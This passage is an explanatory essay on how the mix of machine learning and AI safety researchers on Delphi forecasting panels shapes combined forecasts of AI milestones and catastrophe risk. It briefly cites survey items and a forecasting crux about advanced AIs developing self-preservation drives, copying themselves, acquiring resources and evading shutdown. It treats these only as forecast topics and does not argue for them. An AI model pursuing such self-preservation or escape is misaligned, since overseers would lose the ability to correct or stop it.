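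*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers directly with academics and people in the AI industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The survey received 111 responses, mostly from people who had published machine learning papers. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, ERA:AI in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

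Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of them show how the groups compared:

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
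| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Machine learning and AI safety researchers differed most on whether people are exaggerating the risks and whether humans could simply turn off a dangerous system. Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods can lead to AGI, which suggests that the two fields disagree about what AI will be able to do as well as how dangerous it is. Their views on self-preservation, a central worry in AI safety, were surprisingly close.

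Field says that safety researchers were 9.3% of his respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. But his percentages fit a total of 86, which makes it eight. All nine of the safety group's average scores are exact multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. The gap on whether risks are overstated would be statistically significant even with seven people if they were a random sample of safety researchers, but they weren't, and other safety programmes may attract people with different views.

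The answers also express attitudes rather than probabilities. Two people who strongly agree that researchers should consider catastrophic risks might put those risks at 2% and 50%. A convener therefore can't use Field's averages to work out how many percentage points an extra safety researcher would add to a forecast.

The AI risk panel of Saeri and colleagues was larger, but it can't show whether machine learning and safety researchers forecast differently. They recorded which risks panellists knew about and where they worked, including 102 at universities and nine at companies building the most advanced AI. Neither record separates machine learning researchers from safety researchers, and nearly everyone on the panel worked on AI risk anyway.

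### Do the fields know different things?

Field thinks many machine learning researchers doubt the risks because they haven't encountered the arguments. Of the academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Among people who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

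These figures could equally mean that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

In a small experiment, Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, such as an explanation of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for doubt, a clear statement of them should have had more effect. But a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of work on a subject, so the experiment is only modest evidence against Field's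 explanation.

Safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too. They were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts than the other researchers were, so each group may know something that would change the other's mind.

### Are they answering the same question?

As in the OECD project, some disagreement comes from different readings of the question. On the Millennium Prize question, people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial assistance, while people with low forecasts set a stricter standard. A similar split appeared over which medicines count as AI-discovered. It is unclear whether these readings shaped the forecasts or the reverse, since someone who expects AI to succeed may also be more generous about what counts.

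Another of the panel's questions shows how two people with the same belief can give different answers. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average expert said 23% would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers pointed out that it wasn't a probability.

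Some panellists may have made the same slip. A panellist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and think that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would if it didn't. That panellist should expect 27% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20%). A colleague with identical beliefs who misread the question would answer 10%, and the 17-point gap would look like a disagreement about AI.

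Misreadings like these could explain a difference between fields only if the fields tended to misread questions differently. That is plausible for questions about risk. Field draws on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's observation that people with an engineering approach reason from existing systems, while people with a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced ones. One of Field's respondents complained that people wrongly assume warnings about catastrophe are only about today's type of language model. An engineer thinking of a chatbot might therefore put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, while a safety researcher thinking of a far more capable system might put it at 30%.

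Forecasts also depend on the period they cover and how they define harm. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, 11 concerned and 11 sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. For a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Both groups thought AI could cause severe harm, and much of their disagreement was about how soon and in what way.

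A convener can reduce this problem with little effort by defining the system, the event and the deadline, then asking panellists to describe in a sentence what they are forecasting. If the two fields' forecasts still differ, something else is causing the difference.

### Do people choose a field that fits their views?

People who think AI might kill everyone have a reason to work on safety, and this alone could create a large gap between the two fields' forecasts.

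Suppose that of 1,000 students, 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and 900 put it at 5%. Suppose also that 40% of the worried students and 2% of the others go into safety, and the rest go into machine learning. The safety field would then have 58 people with an average estimate of 36%, and the machine learning field would have 942 people with an average of about 8%. The average estimates would differ by 28 points before anyone had learned anything from working in either field.

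The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group, made up of people already committed to the idea of general AI, gave the earliest median date and the highest estimate of risk. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament may partly have compared two social circles.

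Sceptics can also exclude themselves from the discussion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire".

When people choose a field because of their beliefs, a convener should read agreement within that field differently. If twenty safety researchers all give a high probability of disaster, they may have entered the field because they already believed this, rather than reaching it independently through their work. Machine learning probably has a selection effect too, since people who think a technology is dangerous may be reluctant to build it. Choosing a field because of a belief doesn't make the belief wrong, and some people presumably moved into safety because they examined the evidence and found it alarming.

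Researchers could separate selection from learning by asking students for forecasts before they specialise and again five years later. If the future safety researchers were already far more worried than their classmates, selection would explain most of the gap. If the two groups started out alike and moved apart, the cause would be either what they learned or the influence of their new colleagues. Without such a study, selection seems to be the most likely main cause of the gap on catastrophe, and different readings of the question seem to add to it. Different knowledge probably contributes too, but Field's weak correlations give little reason to think it explains most of the gap.

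### Field as a stand-in for opinion

A convener who gives half the seats to safety researchers may hope to balance the panel's opinions as well as its knowledge. Whether that works depends on how far apart the two fields' average forecasts are and how much forecasts vary within each field.

Suppose answers in each field roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the safety researchers' average is 10 points higher. A randomly chosen safety researcher would then give a higher probability than a randomly chosen machine learning researcher about 61% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected if the averages were equal. With the 40-point gap from the invented example, the figure would be about 87%.

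For most capability milestones, the evidence suggests a difference closer to the smaller gap, so a researcher's field is a poor guide to their opinion. The convener should still recruit from different fields, because their researchers know different things, but shouldn't assume that a balance of fields produces a balance of views. For questions about catastrophe, field is probably a much better guide to someone's answers. Even then, a job title is less reliable than the person's own first-round probability, which the convener will collect anyway.

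Asking candidates for their probabilities before inviting them, and then choosing equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, makes sense when the aim is to find out why people disagree. The institute's follow-up to the tournament did something like this for that reason. But nobody should treat the average of its 22 forecasts as an estimate of the risk, because the organisers had decided in advance how many people would be on each side.

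## What happens when a divided panel sees its own answers?

Panellists give independent probabilities only in the first round. A safety researcher who said 60%, and then learns from the feedback that the panel's median is 20%, might lower their estimate because they have read a machine learning researcher's comment about an obstacle they hadn't thought of. They might also lower it without having read any argument, just because they are uncomfortable being 40 points from the median.

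The median is itself a kind of evidence. If eight well-informed members of a twelve-person panel say 20%, a member who says 60% has some reason to suspect they have missed something. Someone who only wants the best private estimate may be right to move. But the convener wants the group's judgment, which Rowe and Wright (2001) describe as the average of the estimates in the final round. That average already includes the eight people at 20%, so if the other four lower their answers out of respect for the eight, it counts the eight twice.

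### Two panels that drift apart

In the invented example, eight machine learning researchers say 20% and four safety researchers say 60%. Suppose nobody offers any reasons, and in each of two revisions everyone moves 30% of the way towards the panel's median. The median is 20%, so the machine learning researchers stay where they are. The safety researchers drop from 60% to 48%, then to 39.6%. The panel's mean falls:

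First round: (8 × 20% + 4 × 60%) ÷ 12 = 33.3%

After two revisions: (8 × 20% + 4 × 39.6%) ÷ 12 = 26.5%

If the panel instead has four machine learning researchers and eight safety researchers, the median is 60%. The machine learning researchers raise their forecasts to 32% and then 40.4%, which raises the mean from 46.7% to 53.5%.

The choice of panel made a difference of 13.3 points before the feedback and 26.9 points after it, although nobody had learned anything about AI. Each convener would also see the gap between the two fields shrink from 40 points to under 20, and could truthfully report that the panel was moving towards agreement.

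With six people from each field, the median is 40% and both fields move towards it equally, so the mean stays at 40%. But if the convener gives one of the safety seats to a machine learning researcher, the median falls to 20% and the final mean is 28.2%. That one seat changes the final mean by almost 12 points, compared with about three in the first round. Real answers are more spread out, so replacing one person wouldn't move the median this far, but any lopsided panel is likely to drift towards the larger group's view if its members follow the median.

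### What moves real panellists

The 30% is an assumption, and real panellists may move more or less. In *The impact of panel composition and topic on stakeholder perspectives*, Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022) tested whether the mix of people on a panel affects how readily its members revise their answers. They recruited 90 maternal and child health professionals and 90 patients, all women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and randomly assigned them to a panel of 60 professionals, a panel of 60 patients, or a mixed panel with 30 of each.

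Everyone rated the seriousness of 11 outcomes linked to weight gain in pregnancy, from 0 to 100. They then saw their panel's ratings and explanations, discussed them anonymously online for two weeks, and rated the outcomes again. In the discussion, panellists knew only which of the others were professionals and which were patients.

| Group | Answers changed | Answers changed by 10 points or more |
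|---|---|---|
| Patients among patients | 50% | 34% |
| Patients in the mixed panel | 59% | 41% |
| Professionals among professionals | 58% | 42% |
| Professionals in the mixed panel | 53% | 34% |

The patients changed more answers when the panel included professionals, while the professionals changed fewer when it included patients. The two groups were equal in size by design, so a majority can't explain this. The patients may have deferred to the professionals' status or learned from people who knew more about the outcomes.

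The differences are small, and across all the outcomes together the evidence was too weak to rule out chance, though it was stronger for the milder outcomes. For milder outcomes such as an unplanned caesarean, patients changed 72% of their answers in the mixed panel and 54% in the patient-only panel. For the gravest, such as stillbirth, patients in the mixed panel changed slightly fewer answers than those in the patient-only panel. Khodyakov and colleagues rightly present these findings as hypotheses for later studies. There is no correct rating of seriousness, so nobody can say whether the revisions were improvements. If the pattern carries over to AI panels, experts from the field with less standing would change their answers more, even if each field had the same number of seats.

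Forecasts with known answers are better evidence of whether feedback helps. In one of their own experiments, Rowe and Wright found that people who received other panellists' reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than people who received only statistics or no feedback. When they did change them, though, their forecasts tended to become more accurate. So a panel that gets reasons may converge less and still forecast better, and a convener who judges feedback by how much the answers narrow would choose the wrong kind.

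Reasons take much longer to read than a median, and a divided panel may produce many of them. Belton, Wright and colleagues studied how group size and diversity of opinion affect panellists' information load and their interest in the task. The convener can shorten the reading by merging repeated arguments, as long as any argument that only one person made stays in.

### When the minority gives up

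A panellist who disagrees with the majority and doesn't want to change their answer can stop taking part. Conveners make this more likely when they ask only the outliers to defend their answers, as in the early RAND studies, because disagreeing then means extra work in every round.

Suppose two of the four safety researchers leave after the first round. The mean of the remaining first-round answers is 28.0%, down from 33.3%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the other two safety researchers then follow the median as before, the mean ends at 23.9%. A convener who publishes only the first and last means makes it look as if debate lowered the forecast by more than nine points, when departures caused over half of the fall. The convener can separate the two effects in a few minutes by recalculating the first-round mean for only the people who stayed.

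Departures can also produce a consensus without anyone changing their mind. In *Governing rapid technological change*, a study of AI policy, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) counted 60% agreement as low consensus, 70% as medium and 80% as high. By those thresholds, the eight machine learning researchers who say 20% are a low consensus, because they make up 67% of the panel. If three of the four safety researchers left, the same eight would make up 89%, a high consensus.

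Mixing groups doesn't always make people drop out. In the maternal health experiment, about 77% of the patients in the mixed panel answered in both rating rounds, almost the same as in the patient-only panel. Among the professionals, 90% did so in the mixed panel and 77% in the professional-only panel. But these panels had equal numbers of each group and paid everyone who finished, so the result may not hold for a minority of four.

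Consensus is most clearly forced when the convener refuses to stop without it. If the convener of the eight-to-four panel keeps asking until the two fields are within ten points of each other, the panel will need four revisions at the same 30% rate, which will leave the safety researchers at 29.6% and the mean at 23.2%. Requiring a narrower gap would lower the mean further, so the forecast depends on how long the convener keeps asking.

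### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out how far people change their forecasts when they get plenty of reasons and have no majority to follow. The study, the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person follow-up to its 2022 tournament, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to learn why.

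The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, chosen because the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. In this study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

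The project ran through April and May 2023. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. Each pair summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy news, as governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the last gave no explanation.

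Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate either. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. Both groups also thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median probability that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

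The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people in every area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Changing the threshold for disaster narrowed the gap only slightly. The concerned group's median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

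The two groups also had more basic differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and its starting point was the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

Waiting for evidence wouldn't settle much of the disagreement by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by then that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average. The change is small partly because a sceptic who says 0.1% can't also expect a good chance of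 becoming much more worried. Even a 10% chance of moving to 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Adversarial collaborations between scientists seem to have similar results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24% reported no shift. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had refined its theory without giving it up.

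This should make a convener suspicious of quick agreement. If dozens of hours of good argument moved people so little, a Delphi panel that closes half its gap after reading a page of medians may not have been persuaded of anything. The comparison is rough, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and extinction is a harder subject to learn about than whether an AI system will pass a test. Panellists with moderate views on a narrow milestone could well be persuaded more easily, and for good reasons.

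### Designs that keep the disagreement visible

One way for a convener to avoid the drift towards the majority is to report each field's median and reasons separately instead of showing a single median. A panellist then sees that machine learning researchers say 20% and safety researchers say 60%, and has no one number to move towards.

The table compares three kinds of feedback on the invented panels. In each case everyone revises twice, moving 30% of the way towards the panel's median, the panel's mean or the other field's latest median.

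| Machine learning and safety seats | First-round mean | Final mean, following panel median | Final mean, following panel mean | Final mean, following other field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 33.3% | 26.5% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| 6 and 6 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 and 8 | 46.7% | 53.5% | 46.7% | 41.1% |
| Gap between lopsided panels | 13.3 points | 26.9 points | 13.3 points | 2.1 points |

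When feedback shows each field's median separately, the number of seats a field holds hardly affects its influence, because a median from four people gets as much attention as one from eight. The convener has in effect given the two fields equal influence, which may be a mistake if one of them knows much less about the question.

The last column also depends on people taking the other field seriously. They might look only at their own colleagues' median, and the labels would then entrench the division. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign that new information has appeared, though they couldn't rule out that people simply defer to their peers. Hiding the labels in the first exchange of reasons would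 make panellists judge each argument before they know which field it came from.

A convener can also give up consensus as the goal. A Policy Delphi collects the full range of views on a question with no single correct answer, along with the arguments for each view. The convener deliberately chooses a varied panel and treats disagreement as a finding. In a dissensus Delphi, the convener looks for clusters of panellists who answer alike and reports each cluster's position and reasoning. A milestone question eventually has a correct answer, so neither design replaces the forecast, but a convener can borrow from both.

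Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi in 2024 to study how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and European Union institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in all. On several items, the experts rated separately how likely and how desirable a development was. They thought some of the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens more say, were among the less likely. Asking both questions would be useful on a milestone panel too, since it could show whether the people who expect a milestone soon are the ones hoping for it.

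The experts did agree on one point, that whether regulation keeps up with AI will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details. Nobody had pushed them towards this view, because the researchers didn't send back the first round's results in full or ask anyone to revise an answer. They used the first round to write new questions for the second, and let new people join. This design protected minority views but couldn't show whether anyone could be persuaded. The panel also had only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second, so even an open design couldn't show disagreements with people in industry who weren't included.

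Experts can also agree on what they disagree about, which Ortwin Renn calls "consensus on dissent". He reports on a Group Delphi, a version in which the experts meet, about economic measures for the European Green Deal. The experts differed widely on how far the state should intervene in the economy, but broadly agreed on effective carbon pricing and on rejecting subsidies that encourage unsustainable practices. The organisers gave the results to a forum of randomly selected citizens, who presumably learned more from them than they would have from an average of the experts' answers.

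For a numerical forecast, the most useful change is for the convener to stop once answers have settled, whether or not they agree. If machine learning researchers say 22% and safety researchers 55% in two successive rounds, another round will probably add little except pressure to agree. The convener has to check individual answers, because the panel's median can stay the same while they change. In the eight-to-four example, the median is 20% in every round, even though the safety researchers drop by 20 points.

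### Telling learning from conformity

Saeri and colleagues argue that experts in a Delphi study learn from one another's reasoning and clear up misunderstood definitions, which helps distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence. But the rounds alone can't show which has happened, since both narrow the range of answers.

The simplest way to tell persuasion from conformity is to look at who moved. If the minority's arguments were any good, some of the majority should have shifted towards them, and a few people may have moved away from the median. When only the minority moves, and always towards the middle, conformity is the more likely explanation. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* uses data suited to this check, with 1,846 cases from 55 panellists who answered up to 38 questions twice. It models both whether an answer changed and which way it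 moved relative to the group's median.

Some movement towards the middle would happen without any feedback. A panellist whose answers are usually around 50% may say 60% one day and 45% the next. The people furthest above the median in the first round will include several who happened to answer high that day, and their next answers will tend to be lower. The convener can measure this effect, and check panellists' consistency, by asking them to answer a few questions again before they see any feedback.

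Splitting the feedback into two steps makes it easier to see why panellists change their answers. The convener first sends the reasons, without numbers or names, and collects revised probabilities, then sends the medians and asks again. If the safety researchers go from 60% to 52% after the reasons and to 40% after the medians, the arguments account for 8 points and the numbers for 12. The order could affect the result, and a panellist who reads nine arguments against the milestone and two in favour can guess where the majority is. A convener with enough panellists could instead send reasons to a random half and medians to the other half.

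Seed questions are the strictest test, because the majority will turn out to be wrong on some of them. Suppose the panel answers twenty, and on six of them most panellists start on the wrong side of 50%. If panellists in the minority are learning from the exchange, they should keep their answers more often on those six, where their own reasons are better, than on the other fourteen. If they change their answers just as often, they are probably following the majority's numbers. Six questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion about one panel, but a convener who runs several panels could pool the results.

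It also helps to ask everyone who changes an answer why they did. Without these explanations, readers of the adversarial collaboration would probably have attributed the concerned group's entire five-point fall to the sceptics. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and few will write that they wanted to fit in, but the convener can check an explanation that names a specific argument. If a panellist moves an answer by 20 points and can't give a reason, the first-round answer is probably the better record of what they know.

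## How does the mix of fields change the combined probability?

After the first round, the convener has a dozen or so probabilities and usually wants to publish a single combined figure. How much the mix of fields affects that figure depends on the rule for combining the answers. This is clearest in first-round answers, because feedback hasn't yet changed them.

### Three rules and three divisions of seats

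In the invented example, every machine learning researcher says 20% and every safety researcher says 60%. The convener could take the mean or the median of the twelve answers, or a less familiar average, the geometric mean of odds. Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and 60% becomes 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. The convener multiplies the twelve odds together, takes the twelfth root and converts the result back into a probability. With eight machine learning researchers and four safety researchers:

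Combined odds: (0.25⁸ × 1.5⁴)^(1/12) = 0.454

Combined probability: 0.454 ÷ 1.454 = 31.2%

| Machine learning and safety seats | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 33.3% | 20% | 31.2% |
| 6 and 6 | 40.0% | 40% | 38.0% |
| 4 and 8 | 46.7% | 60% | 45.2% |

Reversing the eight-to-four split moves the mean by 13 points, the geometric mean of odds by 14 and the median by 40.

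The mean and the geometric mean of odds are close here only because 20% and 60% are both moderate probabilities. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group ended at a median of 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The mean of these medians is 10.1%, while their geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The higher figure almost entirely determines the mean. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, as does going from 1% to 9%, so the sceptics' very low figure has much more influence on the geometric mean.

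*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to average odds rather than probabilities when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. If the best available estimate is 90%, a panellist can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90. Random errors therefore tend to pull the mean towards 50%. They don't pull the median this way, or arguably an average of odds.

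The drawback of using odds is that one extreme answer can have a large effect. If one machine learning researcher on the eight-to-four panel says 0.1% instead of 20%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 31.2% to 22.3%, while the arithmetic mean falls by less than two percentage points. If anyone says 0%, the combined probability is 0% whatever the other eleven say. A convener who uses odds should tell panellists the lowest and highest permitted answers beforehand.

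### Why the median jumps

The median of twelve answers lies halfway between the sixth and the seventh. When opinion has a single peak, the answers near the middle are close together, so replacing one person hardly changes the median. For example, the median of 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 38, 42, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65% is 40%. Replacing the person who said 15% with someone who says 70% raises it to 43.5%.

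When a panel's answers form two clusters, there may be no answers between them. In the six-to-six panel, the sixth answer is 20% and the seventh is 60%, so the median is 40%, which nobody on the panel gave. Moving a single seat from one field to the other therefore shifts the median by 20 points.

Delphi conveners usually report a median, which is sensible when the panel's estimates cluster around one peak. If a panellist on the eight-to-four panel types 100% by mistake instead of 20%, the median doesn't change, but the mean rises by almost seven percentage points. In a divided panel, however, the median mostly reflects which field has more seats, which the convener decided before collecting any estimates.

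Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 100% when a question has several possible answers. If three panellists each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the three medians add up to 30%. Murphy and colleagues reported averages for their questions about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress because averages add up to 100% whenever each panellist's probabilities do.

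### Averaging the field averages

The convener can remove the effect of how many seats each field has by averaging within each field and then averaging the field averages. The machine learning average is 20% and the safety average is 60%, so the combined probability is 40% whether the split is eight to four, six to six or eleven to one.

This assumes that the two fields deserve equal weight. That may be reasonable when the convener has no idea which field's experts understand the milestone better, but it is still a judgment that the arithmetic can't justify. As with equal seats, the result also depends on how the convener divides the fields. If machine learning counts as two fields and both average 20%, the average of the three field averages is 33.3%.

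A small field's average is also more erratic. If two fields have equal influence and the panel has ten machine learning researchers and two safety researchers, each safety researcher has a quarter of the total influence and each machine learning researcher has a twentieth. If one safety researcher says 90% instead of 60%, the combined probability rises by 7.5 points. The same change by a machine learning researcher would raise it by 1.5 points. Equal influence for fields therefore works best when each field has enough members that one unusual answer has little effect.

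### What diversity does to the error

People who argue for mixed panels often appeal to a piece of algebra about the panel's mean:

Panel's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The outcome counts as 1 if the milestone happens and 0 if it doesn't. Diversity is the average squared distance between the panellists' probabilities and the panel's mean. The identity follows from splitting each panellist's error into two parts, the distance from their answer to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring the sum of these parts gives the square of each plus a cross term. The cross terms average to zero over the panel because the distances above the mean exactly cancel those below it.

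For the eight-to-four panel, the mean is 0.333 and the diversity is:

(8 × 0.133² + 4 × 0.267²) ÷ 12 = 0.036

If the milestone doesn't happen, the average individual squared error is (8 × 0.20² + 4 × 0.60²) ÷ 12 = 0.147. Subtracting 0.036 leaves 0.111, which is the panel's squared error (0.333²). If the milestone does happen, the average individual squared error is 0.480 and the panel's is 0.444, again a difference of 0.036. The identity holds for any set of answers, but only when the convener combines them with the mean.

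The mean is therefore never worse than the panellists are on average. A more diverse panel isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because changing who sits on the panel also changes the average individual error. If twelve machine learning researchers all say 20% and the milestone doesn't happen, the panel has no diversity and its squared error is 0.04. The six-to-six panel has a diversity of 0.04 and an average individual error of 0.20, so its error is 0.16, four times as large.

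If the milestone happens, the mixed panel does better than the machine learning panel, with an error of 0.36 against 0.64. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which panel was the better choice. It is fairer to compare the panels over many similar milestones on which the fields give the same answers. If 40% of those milestones happen, the mixed panel's average error is 0.24, while both single-field panels have 0.28. If only 20% happen, the machine learning panel has 0.16 and the mixed panel has 0.20. The mixed panel beats both single-field panels only if between 30% and 50% of the milestones happen, because its forecast of 40% is then closer to the actual share than either 20% or 60%.

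Mixing fields helps when one field's estimates are too low and the other's are too high. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* finds that small, socially diverse crowds can outperform uniform ones only if people's social identity predicts their judgments, the effect is at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. In seven survey studies, judgments rarely met these conditions, and diversity usually improved accuracy very slightly.

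That research was about social groups, and someone's profession may well predict their forecast of an AI milestone better than their age or sex does. But the gap between fields appears fairly small in the evidence on capability milestones, so even the second condition may fail. A convener who mixes fields and uses the mean should expect some protection against choosing the wrong field, but shouldn't promise much more.

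### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Averaging also works by cancelling errors. If one panellist's estimate is too high and another's is too low, their average is usually closer to the truth than either estimate. People who have read the same papers and trained in the same methods tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates cancels less of the error.

The effective number of panellists measures how much this costs. Suppose there are n panellists whose errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and suppose that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. (An error here is the distance from the best probability that anyone could have given using all the available information.) The expected squared error of the panel's mean is:

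σ² ÷ n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A panel of m people with independent errors would have an expected squared error of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twelve people from one field with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 12 ÷ 6.5 = 1.8 independent people. Twelve more from the same field would raise this only to 1.9, and no number of them could raise it above 2.

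If the panel has six people from each of two fields, the correlation is still 0.5 within a field but only 0.1 between fields. Twelve people form 66 pairs, of which 30 are within a field and 36 are across fields. The average correlation is therefore (30 × 0.5 + 36 × 0.1) ÷ 66 = 0.28, and the panel is equivalent to 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.28) = 2.9 independent people. If a typical panellist's error is 20 points, the mean forecast is typically off by about 15 points for the single-field panel, 12 for the mixed panel and 6 for twelve fully independent people.

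A panel can get this benefit without an exactly equal split. With eight people from one field and four from the other, the effective number is 2.7. With eleven and one, it is 2.1, so a single outsider raises the effective number more than doubling the original panel would.

The correlations in this example are assumptions, but economists have measured real ones. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, for up to four quarters ahead. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80–0.84 for economic growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation. The survey has had about 40 participants a quarter since 1990. By the formula, 40 such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts for growth and 1.5–1.7 for inflation.

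Adding more people to a group of similar forecasters therefore soon stops helping. For inflation one quarter ahead, Diebold and colleagues estimate that averaging five forecasts cuts the squared error to 66% of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen cuts it to 61%. For growth, the figures are 84% and 82%. They conclude that most of the gain comes from the first five to ten forecasters. These figures are averages over all possible groups of each size from the survey, so a particular group of five may do much better or worse.

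In a milder example, people at Duke University guessed a dollar figure whose true value was $69. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports an average error of $45 for one person, $35 for the average of two people's guesses and $30 for the average of three. Independent errors would have given roughly $32 for two and $26 for three. The figures fit a correlation of about 0.2 between people's errors, so the guessers shared some of their mistakes, but far fewer than the economists did.

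Diebold and colleagues tested the assumption that all forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated, and rejected it. But they also proved that the assumption isn't needed to calculate the average error of groups of a given size. The convener can put the forecasters' average variance and average covariance into the formula and get the same result as if everyone were alike.

For a milestone panel, the harder problem is estimating the correlation, since nobody knows the errors until the deadline. Seed questions can help if the panel answers enough of them, preferably ones with numerical answers, such as the best score on a test next year. When a yes-or-no event surprises everyone, all their errors move in the same direction, and the correlation looks high even if the panellists reasoned separately. Some of the correlation among the economists probably has the same cause, because a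 recession that nobody foresaw makes all their growth forecasts too high.

The formula also leaves out shared bias. If every field relies on the same inflated test scores and every forecast is 15 points too high as a result, so is the mean, however many fields are on the panel. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, describe the classic case for averaging as one in which judgments are largely unbiased as well as independent.

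### Accurate panellists or varied ones?

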